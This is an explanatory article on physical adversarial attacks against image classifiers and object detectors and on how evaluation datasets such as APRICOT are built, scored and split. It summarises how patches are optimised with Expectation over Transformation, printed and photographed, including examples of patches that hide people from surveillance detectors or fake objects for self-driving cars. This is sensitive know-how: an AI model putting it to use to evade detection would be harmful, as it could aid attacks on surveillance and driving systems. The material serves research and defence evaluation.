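# Dataset design for evaluating physical adversarial attacks on vision models

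## What is a physical adversarial attack, and why does testing one need its own dataset?

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a physical object, made so that a computer-vision model gives a wrong answer about a photograph of the scene. The change might be a sticker on a road sign, a patterned shirt or a printed disc on a table. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish physical from digital attacks by when the attacker acts. A digital attacker edits the pixels of an image after the camera has taken it, while a physical attacker alters the object (or sometimes the lens) beforehand. The physical attacker therefore needs no access to the computer that runs the model, but cannot control the final pixels, which depend on the printer, the light and the camera. This lack of control causes most of the difficulty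 in testing these attacks.

### Classifiers, detectors and how they err

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list, and the most probable class is its answer. An object detector finds objects within a whole scene and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in YOLO v2, a detector that several early attacks targeted. The model divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For every box it outputs a position, a probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. It then discards boxes whose combined score falls below a threshold and removes near-duplicates. Researchers measure how well a predicted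 box matches the true box by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. An adversarial patch is instead a plainly visible pattern, confined to one region of the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a standard classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker next to the banana and photographed the table again, and the classifier labelled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. They believe this happens because a classifier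 has to give one label to a scene that holds several things, and the patch produces a stronger signal than any real object does.

An attack on a detector can make it report an object that is absent or miss one that is present. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) calls the first kind a false positive attack and gives the example of a patch on the road that a self-driving car's detector reports as another car, so that the vehicle brakes or swerves unnecessarily. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) demonstrates the second kind with a cardboard square of about 40 cm that a person holds in front of their body so that a person detector misses them.

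An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce one chosen wrong answer, as the toaster sticker is, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. It is white-box if the attacker optimised the pattern with access to the model under test, and black-box if not. Black-box attackers often optimise the pattern on other models and rely on it also working on the model under test. Brown and colleagues, for example, optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. The same printed patch can therefore be a white-box attack on one model and a black-box attack on another, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model the attacker used and which model the tester ran.

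### Expectation over Transformation

An attacker with white-box access repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels using the model's gradient (the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the score of the wrong answer). A pattern that works for one exact image often stops working when the camera moves. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed stop signs altered in this way on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. With one of their attacks, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as unaltered prints at 0.5 metres, but 96% as often at 1.5 metres.

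The standard remedy comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image or surface texture, and $x'$ is the altered version the attacker is looking for. $T$ is a distribution of transformations, such as rotations and changes of size or brightness, and $t$ is one drawn at random, so the model receives $t(x')$. $P(y_t\mid t(x'))$ is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen class $y_t$ (the subscript stands for "target"). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws. $d$ measures how different the altered version looks from the original after both undergo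 the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.

A patch does not need to look like anything in particular, so Brown and colleagues drop the second term and average over backgrounds and positions as well:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T,\,l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $A(p,x,l,t)$ transforms the patch $p$ by $t$ and pastes it into the image $x$ at the location $l$. $X$ is a set of training images, $L$ a distribution of locations, $\hat y$ the target class and $\hat p$ the finished patch. A hiding attack uses a different quantity inside the brackets. Eykholt and colleagues, for instance, lower the highest stop-sign probability in any box of the image until it falls below the detection threshold.

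For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues chose a $T$ that allowed any rotation and let the simulated light vary by a factor of 0.5 to 2, but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. They note that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and that a wider distribution generally requires a more visible change to the object. A test that repeats the attacker's simulated conditions will therefore tend to overstate how well the attack works under other conditions.

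### From the optimised pattern to the model's input

After the optimisation, the attacker prints the pattern. Printers reproduce a limited range of colours and get some of those wrong, so many attacks include a non-printability score. The version that Thys and colleagues use sums each pixel's distance to the nearest colour that a common printer can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied between 3D prints, so they included random colour errors in $T$ instead of using a fixed list of printable colours. They scaled each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

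Someone then has to position the printed patch. During optimisation, Thys and colleagues always placed their patch at the centre of the person, and even in computer-edited images it failed mostly when it was off-centre. When they filmed people with the printed version, holding it in the correct position seemed "quite important".

Photographing the pattern degrades it further. Distance reduces the number of pixels that cover the pattern, angle deforms it, and the sensor adds blur and noise. Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss with an office printer and a phone, in ordinary indoor light and with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. They defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after printing and photographing. They compared two attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of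 0 to 255. On the digital images, the classifier was 36.3% accurate under a crude one-step attack and 1.0% accurate under a finer iterative attack. On the photographs, its accuracy was almost unchanged under the one-step attack, at 36.4%, but rose to 60.0% under the iterative attack. The destruction rates were 12.5% and 72.2%, respectively. The attack that was weaker on digital images was therefore stronger on photographs, which nobody could have predicted from the digital results alone.

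The last step is to prepare the photograph for the model by compressing, resizing and sometimes cropping it. In further tests on digital images, Kurakin and colleagues found that JPEG compression, blur and noise destroyed many more adversarial examples than changes in brightness and contrast did. Cropping can help the attacker, as the dispute over adversarial stop signs showed.

### One stop sign, several answers

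In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier misidentified it as the attackers intended in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. Within months, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. The classifier had received a close crop of the sign, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which Lu and colleagues argued removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. They concluded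 there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector.

The 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues soon contradicted that conclusion by adapting the attack to detectors. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of outdoor frames when a full poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. The poster, optimised on YOLO, also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor frames.

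Both sides' results were valid for their own set-ups, but they had tested different models on a handful of signs and videos, so neither result supports broad conclusions. Even the original classifier attack has no single success rate. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) re-created it on the same classifier and got 95.6%, which matches neither the original laboratory figure nor the road figure. It also reports 100% accuracy on unaltered signs, compared with 91% in the original paper. The 91% was measured on a standard collection of road-sign images and the 100% on signs photographed for the new test, so the difference probably has more to do with the images than with the classifier.

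### Why neither ordinary collections nor a few photographs will do

An ordinary test dataset cannot answer such questions because it does not contain the adversarial patterns. Thys and colleagues note that the images used to evaluate person detectors do not typically include anything designed to mislead them. Adding a patch to the images digitally only partly solves this problem. When Thys and colleagues did so on a pedestrian dataset, their best patch cut the share of people detected to 26.5%, compared with 87.1% for a patch of random noise. (The figure without any patch is 100% by construction, because they used the detector's own bounding boxes as the ground truth.) The result for the noise patch shows that covering part of a person accounts for only a small part of the drop. They give no comparable figure for the printed patch, which they filmed and judged only by saying that it "seems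 to work quite well".

Ten photographs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. Even if the attack succeeds in all ten, the true rate could still be as low as about 70% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that the photographs are independent, which video frames are not. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports a physical test set of 7,351 frames, but they come from two sites and three vehicles. With only two sites, the sample size for estimating how the patches would perform at a third is closer to two than to seven thousand.

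The number of attacked objects matters in the same way. Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs each of a 3D-printed turtle and a baseball. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. In simulation, they had tested 200 objects and found an average success rate of 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points across objects. If physical objects vary as much, the average for two of them has a standard error of about 15 points, however many photographs one takes of each.

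The choice of test pictures also changes the result. Kurakin and colleagues tested their one-step attack on randomly chosen pictures and on pictures for which it had already worked in digital form. After the pictures were printed, the classifier was wrong on 63.6% of the first group and 94.9% of the second. Both figures are valid, the first for an attacker who cannot choose the picture and the second for one who can, but a paper that reported only one would be easy to misread. Some errors are also not caused by the attack. In the A4 test by Lu and colleagues, YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres.

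Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) conclude in *REAP* that small printed tests are generally only a proof of concept. The samples are too small for statistical claims, and results from different papers are not comparable because every group uses its own angles, distances, lighting and sometimes printers. The 2017 stop-sign paper had already noted that no standard method existed. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still describes physical evaluation as often unsystematic and tending to rely on isolated successes. Its protocol shows the patches on a screen, with a black screen and random noise as baselines, which makes the conditions easier to control but leaves out the effects of printing.

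Results from separate papers on clothing attacks can't be used to rank one paper's garments against another's, as two recent examples show. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success above 90% at most viewing angles around the wearer. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested its garments on five volunteers and left two earlier attacks out of the comparison because the special materials needed to make them were unavailable. Both papers include control garments, so the comparisons within each paper provide some evidence. Better optimisation will not make the results comparable across papers. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that EOT and printability terms improve how attackers generate patches but do not by themselves solve the evaluation problem.

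With a shared dataset, everyone tests their models on the same images, so differences in results reflect the models rather than the photographs. There are three ways to get such images. The first is to photograph printed patches in real places. APRICOT (Braunegg et al.) does this, and its images include every loss between printer and model, but the method is slow and the patches can't be changed afterwards. The second is digital insertion, in which software adds a patch to an existing photograph. REAP (Hingun et al.) does this with road signs. Digital insertion is easy to repeat with new patches, but it is only as realistic as the software's treatment of light and perspective. The third is full simulation, in which a program such as the driving simulator CARLA renders the whole scene. This gives complete control over the camera and objects, but is the least realistic of the three.

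## How was the first public dataset of printed patches built?

APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged in Context) consists of 1,011 photographs that 20 volunteers took in public places in the summer of 2019. Braunegg and colleagues built it at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. They wanted to find out how dangerous printed patches are outside the laboratory and to give developers of defences a common test. They designed the photographs for use alongside COCO, a large public collection of everyday pictures with labelled objects, on which many detectors are trained.

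### Sixty patches for three detectors

All the patches are false positive attacks. Braunegg and colleagues chose ten COCO classes as targets: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. For each class they made a circular and a square patch against each of three detectors, for a total of 60 patches. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, and SSD and RetinaNet, which do both in one pass. All three came pretrained from a public collection of TensorFlow models, so other researchers could obtain the exact models attacked.

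The dataset's creators adapted ShapeShifter, an earlier method for making adversarial stop signs. They removed its constraints on shape and colour and put random COCO photographs behind the pattern so that the patch would not depend on one setting. They then optimised each patch for 500 steps using Expectation over Transformation, with rotations through the full circle and sizes from 5% to 50% of the image. The optimisation lowered a loss that is small when the detector reports the target class.

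The simulated transformations included no shear, so they did not imitate the side views that appear in the photographs. They also never made the patch smaller than 5% of the image, whereas it generally occupies about 2% of each photograph. Most of the photographs therefore test the patches at smaller sizes than those used to optimise them.

### Printing and photographing

The team printed every patch on a Canon PRO-100 series printer at its high-quality setting, using 12-inch sheets of heavy, non-reflective matte card. The circles are 10 inches (about 25 cm) across, and the squares have 10-inch sides. The digital patterns for the SSD patches were 256 pixels across and the others were 600, so one pattern pixel is about 1 mm wide on an SSD patch and about 0.4 mm on the rest. Braunegg and colleagues assumed that this difference in resolution would not matter with phone cameras. That seems reasonable,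 since a square patch covering 2% of a 12-megapixel photograph is only about 490 pixels across, too few to record all the detail in a 600-pixel pattern. Still, the SSD patches differ from the others in resolution as well as in the detector used to generate them.

Each volunteer received three randomly assigned patches and was told to photograph them in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, while varying the distance, angle and composition. This produced 10 to 42 photographs of each patch, with a median of 15. Every photograph contains exactly one patch, and the team drew a bounding box around it and labelled the viewing angle and any bending of the card. They then split the photographs by photographer into a development set of 138 photographs of six patches and a test set of 873 photographs of 54 patches.

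Letting people choose their own shots produced much more variety than earlier laboratory tests had, but the team could not control how often each condition occurred. The volunteers mostly stood well back, so the patch takes up less than 10% of the image in 947 of the 1,011 photographs and more than 20% in only 17. With 20 people photographing three patches each, it appears that only one person photographed any given patch, so a patch may have done badly because of how that person photographed it.

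### What counts as a successful attack

Braunegg and colleagues score a photograph by running a detector on it and checking each output box against three conditions. They count the photograph as a "fooling event" if at least one box meets all three, and also as a targeted success if such a box carries the patch's target class.

A box must have a confidence above 0.30, the standard threshold in the model collection. They found that the boxes on patches had about the same spread of confidence as the detectors' other boxes, so a stricter threshold would not have separated the two.

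The box must also overlap the patch's box with an IoU of at least 0.10, which excludes mistakes elsewhere in the picture. The threshold is far below the usual 0.5 because the patches sometimes produce several small detections instead of one large one. A small box entirely inside the patch has an IoU equal to the fraction of the patch it covers, so it needs to cover only a tenth. Raising the minimum to 0.50 lowered the success rates only slightly, because most of the small boxes came with a larger one.

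Finally, they discard any box more than twice the size of the patch's own box. Without this limit, if a patch were lying on a bench and the detector correctly reported the bench, that detection could count as a successful attack. A bench box that contains the patch's box and is five times as large has an IoU of 0.2 with it, which would be enough. With the limit, a box that encloses the whole patch needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. The team needed this workaround because nobody had labelled the benches and other ordinary objects in the photographs. Braunegg and colleagues' documentation for the dataset now lists such labels, so a tester can check directly whether a box belongs to a real object.

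Some unwanted cases can still meet all three conditions, such as a real bag or laptop that is about the same size as the patch and partly behind it. More importantly, the rule applies regardless of why the detector reported an object. Braunegg and colleagues report that the detectors often took circular patches for kites, umbrellas, frisbees or doughnuts, and square ones for televisions, books, handbags or kites. A brightly coloured disc looks rather like a frisbee whatever is printed on it, so some of the untargeted successes are probably reactions to shape and colour. APRICOT has no control patches or clean versions of the same scenes to show how many.

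This objection is weaker for targeted successes, but it still applies. Some patches contain areas that resemble their target, such as apple-like shapes in an apple patch. Braunegg and colleagues argue that such a patch is still adversarial if it draws a stronger response than a real apple would, but the scoring rule doesn't test whether it does.

### Digital and photographed patches compared

For comparison, the team digitally inserted each patch into 15 random COCO photographs, at any rotation and at 5% to 25% of the image. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded, for each pairing of the detector used to make the patch and the detector tested. All the figures are for models from 2019 and are not estimates of how current detectors would do.

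| Patch optimised on | Detector tested | Targeted, digital | Targeted, photographed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Faster R-CNN | SSD | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| SSD | SSD | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
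| SSD | RetinaNet | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| RetinaNet | SSD | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

All nine untargeted rates are lower for the photographs, by 32 to 50 percentage points. Eight of the nine targeted rates are lower too. The exception is the rate for patches made for SSD and tested on Faster R-CNN, which rose from 0.08 to 0.14. In the photographs, these patches fooled Faster R-CNN more often than they fooled SSD.

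Braunegg and colleagues conclude that the digital and physical results correlate, so an attacker can develop a patch digitally with some confidence that it will work in the real world. For targeted attacks, the table supports this only loosely. When each was tested on its own detector, RetinaNet patches did much better than SSD patches digitally (0.39 against 0.23) but worse in photographs (0.03 against 0.06).

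The untargeted results for photographs differ in that they depend much more on the detector under test than on the one used to make the patch. Faster R-CNN reported something on 33% to 43% of the patches, RetinaNet on 29% to 34% and SSD on 15% to 20%. RetinaNet's rate was lowest for the patches optimised on RetinaNet itself. If the adversarial pattern caused most of these detections, one would expect the white-box patches to have a clear advantage. They don't, which again suggests that the detectors were reacting partly to a bright object with a sharp outline.

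### How much of the drop comes from patch size

The fall from 0.50 to 0.17 may reflect patch size as well as the effects of printing and photographing, because the digital patches were much larger in the image. Braunegg and colleagues sort the patches into small (under 10% of the image), medium (10% to 20%) and large (over 20%). The small group includes 100 of the 300 digital images with Faster R-CNN patches and 333 of the 344 photographs.

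Targeted attacks succeed far more often with larger patches. In the digital test on Faster R-CNN, patches made for that model succeeded in 7% of images when small, 64% when medium and 83% when large. Medium and large patches, which are rare in the photographs, therefore account for almost all of the overall 50% success rate.

The published counts make it possible to correct for this roughly. One takes the digital success rate for each size group and weights it by the number of photographs in that group. For Faster R-CNN patches on Faster R-CNN the calculation is

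$$\frac{333\times0.07+9\times0.64+2\times0.83}{344}\approx0.09$$

This estimates the result the digital test would have given with the photographs' mix of sizes. The "adjusted" columns below show the same calculation for each detector, tested on its own patches.

| Detector | Targeted: digital | Targeted: adjusted | Targeted: photographed | Untargeted: digital | Untargeted: adjusted | Untargeted: photographed |
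|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| SSD | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| RetinaNet | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

For targeted attacks, the adjustment removes the whole drop for Faster R-CNN and SSD and most of it for RetinaNet, but for untargeted attacks, most of the drop remains. That remainder still mixes the effect of printing with the effect of size, because each size group spans a wide range. A small digital patch covered at least 5% of the image, while a typical photographed one covered about 2%. Detectors usually shrink a photograph before processing it. On an input of 300 by 300 pixels, a square patch would be 67 pixels across at 5% of the image and 42 at 2%.

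The Faster R-CNN result is odd because its photographed patches had a higher success rate than the adjusted digital figure, despite being printed and even smaller. Chance may explain some of this, since the digital rate for small patches is based on about seven successes in 100 images. The photographs are also unevenly spread over only 20 patches, so one or two effective patches photographed many times could raise the average. Success rates for individual patches would help settle this. Isolating the effect of printing would require a digital copy of each photographed patch at the same size, position and angle.

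Patch size matters within the photographs as well. SSD's own patches achieved about 20 targeted successes in 331 photographs, and about 17 of those came from the 34 photographs in which the patch was medium or large. The groups are too small to estimate this effect precisely, though. For Faster R-CNN, the targeted attack succeeded in all nine photographs of medium patches and both photographs of large ones. Even if the photographs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate would extend down to 66% for medium patches and 16% for large ones.

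The results for the two large-patch photographs also make it unclear how to read the untargeted columns. For RetinaNet, the published targeted rate on these photographs is 1.00 and the untargeted rate is 0.00, which is impossible if every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. Either the entry is a misprint or the untargeted figures leave out detections of the target class. If they do leave them out, the total share of fooled photographs is higher than the untargeted rate.

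Grouping the patches by shape gives larger groups, but the results are no easier to interpret. When Faster R-CNN's own patches were tested on it in photographs, the circular ones had an untargeted rate of 0.59 and the square ones 0.26. The squares had done slightly better in the digital test, at 0.95 against 0.84. The circles and squares carry different patterns, and different volunteers may have photographed them at different distances, so shape is one of several possible causes of the gap in photographs.

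### What the dataset made possible

Braunegg and colleagues used the photographs to test several ways of detecting patches. They considered it too expensive to collect enough physical photographs for training, so they trained a patch detector on COCO images with digitally inserted patches. On the APRICOT test set, it reached an average precision of 0.943 at an IoU of 0.5 (this measure accounts for both missed patches and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Training on patches of random noise worked almost as well, so the detector may have learned to find colourful printed shapes more than adversarial patterns.

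They also tried methods that need no examples of patches. One re-ran part of a Faster R-CNN several times, randomly switching off half the units in one layer, and measured how much the predicted class changed. This helped pick out the 273 detections caused by patches among the 4,428 on the test set. Another method compressed and reconstructed small windows of each photograph and flagged those it reconstructed poorly. It found patches but also flagged foliage.

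Defences that remove a patch must identify exactly which pixels belong to it, but APRICOT originally marked patches only with boxes. More than a fifth of the box around a circular patch is background. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) therefore released APRICOT-Mask, for which three annotators outlined every patch by hand. The masks also gave tighter boxes. At the time, Liu and colleagues knew of no other public dataset of physical attacks on object detectors.

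Their own defence, SAC, uses a segmentation network to find the patch's pixels and then paints them black. They trained it on APRICOT's test set and reported results on the development set, the reverse of what the names suggest, so the test set is unsuitable for evaluating that trained network. Their Faster R-CNN was a different version from the one the patches attacked, which makes this a black-box test. SAC cut the targeted success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 to 3 out of 138 photographs, across six patches.

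The development set has 138 photographs, so each one changes the success rate by 0.72 percentage points, which is too coarse for ranking good defences. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an attack success rate of 2.27% for a defence that needs no training on patches, and describe this as only 0.1 points worse than SAC. No whole number of photographs out of 138 gives 2.27%, but three out of 132 does, so both defences may have failed on three photographs and the gap may only reflect a different total, though this is a guess. Jing and colleagues also noticed that an older defence, Jedi, lowered the success rate on these photographs without locating the patches, which they attribute to the resizing in its processing. A lower success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence works as intended, and comparing the defence's output with the masks helps to check this.

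Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, used the larger test set and the same three types of detector. They call the attacks white-box, but they took their detectors from another software library, so the trained parameters probably differ from those the patches were optimised against. Without any defence, they measured an average targeted rate of 0.082 and an untargeted rate of 0.424. They consider this consistent with the original paper, and overall it is, but their untargeted rate for Faster R-CNN was 0.589, compared with 0.43 for that detector's own patches in the original. Different parameters could explain the gap. The scoring could also explain it, because the rule Ma and colleagues give includes the confidence and IoU conditions but no limit on box size. The rule in Liu and colleagues' paper also omits this limit.

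Their results also bear on the question of shape. When they applied SAC to the photographs, SSD's untargeted rate rose from 0.315 to 0.437. PAD also fills the area it removes with black, and Ma and colleagues saw Faster R-CNN and SSD detect objects on the blacked-out areas. A black shape has no adversarial pattern, so the outline alone can be enough for a fooling event, and a defence can remove the attack completely and still score badly on the untargeted measure. The blacked-out patches are the nearest thing to a control patch in the APRICOT results, but they are an imperfect control because SAC misses some patches and blackens other parts of the picture.

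Ma and colleagues avoid the black shapes by replacing suspicious areas with content from an image-generating model. Their average untargeted rate was 0.248, compared with 0.250 for the best earlier defence, NutNet. The difference is about two photographs in 873. On targeted attacks, their rate was 0.013 and PAD's was 0.017, also a difference of only a few photographs.

APRICOT has also become part of standard testing software. Armory, a toolkit for evaluating defences, lists both sets in its *Adversarial Datasets* documentation and lets users select only the photographs whose patches target a given detector. The documentation also describes a successor, D-APRICOT, which replaces the printed patches with green screens. APRICOT's sixty patches are a small sample of what an attacker could make. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) introduces a dataset with 94 types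 of patch, optimised on 11 detectors, and presents the greater variety as an advantage over APRICOT. In April 2026, *The Unseen Adversaries* still described the lack of patch datasets as a significant limit on developing defences, and noted that several research groups had built in-house collections instead.

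## Why split the photographs by photographer, and how many are needed?

Braunegg and colleagues split APRICOT by photographer, so all of one person's photographs are in either the development set or the test set. This is a group-disjoint split, which keeps each group of related photographs together. Researchers tune a method on the 138 development photographs and report its results on the 873 test photographs. Assigning each photograph at random would be simpler, but it risks leakage, where information shared between the two sets makes a method look better than it would on new photographs.

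Related photographs also make a test set effectively smaller than its number of photographs, however the data is split. Fifty photographs by one person give less information about photographs in general than one each by fifty people.

### What one person's photographs have in common

A volunteer with a phone uses the same lens, sensor and automatic processing for every picture. Image sensors also have slight fixed differences between pixels, which forensic analysts use to match a photograph to a camera. People have habits, such as standing at a certain distance, centring the subject or going to places near home. APRICOT's volunteers took all their pictures in one summer, and since each had three patches to photograph, many probably took more than one patch on the same outing. People also tend to take more than one shot of the same scene, which produces near-duplicates.

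If someone had drawn the 138 development photographs at random from all 1,011, a patch with 15 photographs, the median, would have had an 89% chance of appearing in both sets. A person with 50 photographs would have had a chance above 99.9%.

A method tuned on such a development set could exploit the overlap in ways that would not help with a stranger's photograph of a new patch. A trained patch detector could memorise the colours of one patch and find it again in the test photographs, without learning what adversarial patches have in common. It could also learn to associate patches with a particular café table. Even a method with a single adjustable threshold would gain a little, because the threshold would suit the distances and lighting that the photographers in the test set prefer.

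Leakage only affects methods trained or tuned on the photographs. APRICOT's patches attack detectors that were trained on COCO, not on the photographs, so Braunegg and colleagues could safely compute attack success rates over all 1,011. The split matters for defences. For one defence, the team used the development set to fit a formula that combined two measures of whether a patch had caused a detection. On the test set, the combination was only marginally better than one of the measures alone. With a random split, it would have been hard to tell whether that small gain was real.

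A split by photographer can still leave a shortcut if the clean images come from a different source. For experiments that need images without patches, Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding COCO's validation and test images to the two sets, so that about 2.5% of the images contain a patch. All the patched images are then 12-megapixel phone photographs from 2019, while the clean ones are older and much smaller. A method that labels whole images as clean or patched could score well by recognising the source instead of the patch.

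### Evidence from camera traps

Braunegg and colleagues did not try a random split for comparison, so their results don't show how large the leak would have been. The closest evidence about cameras comes from iWildCam, a dataset for identifying species in pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists illumination, camera angle and background among the things that differ between traps, and these also differ between photographers.

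*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models on data unlike their training data, sets aside all of these pictures from some camera locations for validation and testing. It then splits the pictures from the remaining locations by date into training, validation and test sets. Each model therefore gets two test scores, one for familiar cameras on new dates and one for cameras it has never seen.

An earlier version of the benchmark divided the familiar cameras' pictures at random, image by image. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares the two versions by training many models and plotting each one's score on familiar cameras against its score on new ones. With the split by date, the two scores rose together roughly along a line, so a model that did better on familiar cameras usually did better on new ones too. This relationship was much weaker with the random split. Models first trained on a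 large general image collection nearly all scored high on familiar cameras, but their scores on new cameras varied widely, so the random test could not be used to tell which of them would do well there.

The suggested explanation is that the camera traps take pictures in bursts. A random split puts frames from the same burst in both the training and test sets, and these frames often show the same animal in the same spot. The two experiments also differed in image size, training settings and label cleaning, but the researchers were confident that the split was the main cause. Even the split by date left some near-duplicates, particularly empty frames from one camera at similar times of day.

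A random split probably leaks less with APRICOT's phone photographs than with camera-trap images, because a camera trap never moves and its background is almost constant, whereas APRICOT's volunteers walked around. The comparison is still worrying, because the random split raised some scores more than others. If every score had risen by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and a researcher could still have chosen the best defence.

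### Keeping patches and attack methods apart

*The Unseen Adversaries* directly compares tests on familiar and new patches. It digitally inserts each of ten existing patches into the same 2,000 photographs from ImageNet (a large collection for training classifiers) and 2,000 from COCO. For each patch, it uses 1,200 images from each collection for training and 800 for testing. Its patch detectors combine a pretrained network, which turns an image into a list of features, with a simple classifier that labels the features as clean or patched. In the "seen" test, the training and test images carry the same patch. In the "unseen" test, the detectors are trained on one patch and tested on the other nine.

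With the same type of simple classifier and COCO photographs, a detector that used the older network VGG16 averaged 98% accuracy on seen patches and 71% on unseen ones. One that used a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, fell from 97% to 80%. (Guessing would score 50% with equal numbers of clean and patched images.) The best result on seen patches was 99.3%, for VGG16 with another classifier. As with the camera traps, a developer who relied on the easier test, here the one on seen patches, would have chosen the wrong model, because VGG16 was nine points worse on unseen patches when both networks used the same classifier.

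The choice of training patch also had a large effect on the VGG16 detector's average accuracy on unseen patches, which ranged from 59% to 80%.

Training on a single patch is an extreme case, and a detector that had seen many patches would probably lose less. Braunegg and colleagues' own patch detector did well on APRICOT's printed patches after training only on digitally inserted ones, but they had made both sets with the same general method. All ten patches in *The Unseen Adversaries* also come from one earlier dataset, whose creators optimised them against the same three classifiers, so neither experiment tests a defence against a new attack method.

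To test that, researchers would have to hold back every patch that a given method produced, rather than just individual patches. This may matter because Braunegg and colleagues cite earlier work on digital attacks in which a detector trained on one kind of attack also recognised weaker attacks but not stronger ones.

*The Unseen Adversaries* also has a possible leak through the backgrounds. The same photographs appear under all ten patches. If the creators split the images 3:2 separately for each patch, a photograph could be in the training set with one patch and in the test set with another. Because the clean images are different photographs, a detector could then label the test image correctly by recognising its background. The paper gives the ratio but doesn't specify whether all patched versions of a photograph went into the same set. Splitting the photographs before adding the patches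 would prevent this leak.

### Did each patch have only one photographer?

APRICOT's development and test sets share no photographers or patches, probably because of how the team handed out the patches. Twenty volunteers with three patches each make 60 assignments, and there are exactly 60 patches, each with at least ten photographs. If the volunteers photographed only the patches they were given, each patch must have had exactly one photographer, because a patch with two would have left another with none. Two people would then have taken all the development photographs, and the other 18 all the test photographs.

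The published numbers fit this, since the two sets contain 6 and 54 patches, both multiples of three. But it is still an inference, because Braunegg and colleagues don't state how many people photographed each patch, and the annotations they list don't include the photographer.

Statisticians call this arrangement nested because each patch is photographed by only one person. If one patch fools a detector in 60% of its photographs and another in 20%, more photographs by the same two people would make both estimates more precise, but would not show whether the pattern or the photographer caused the difference.

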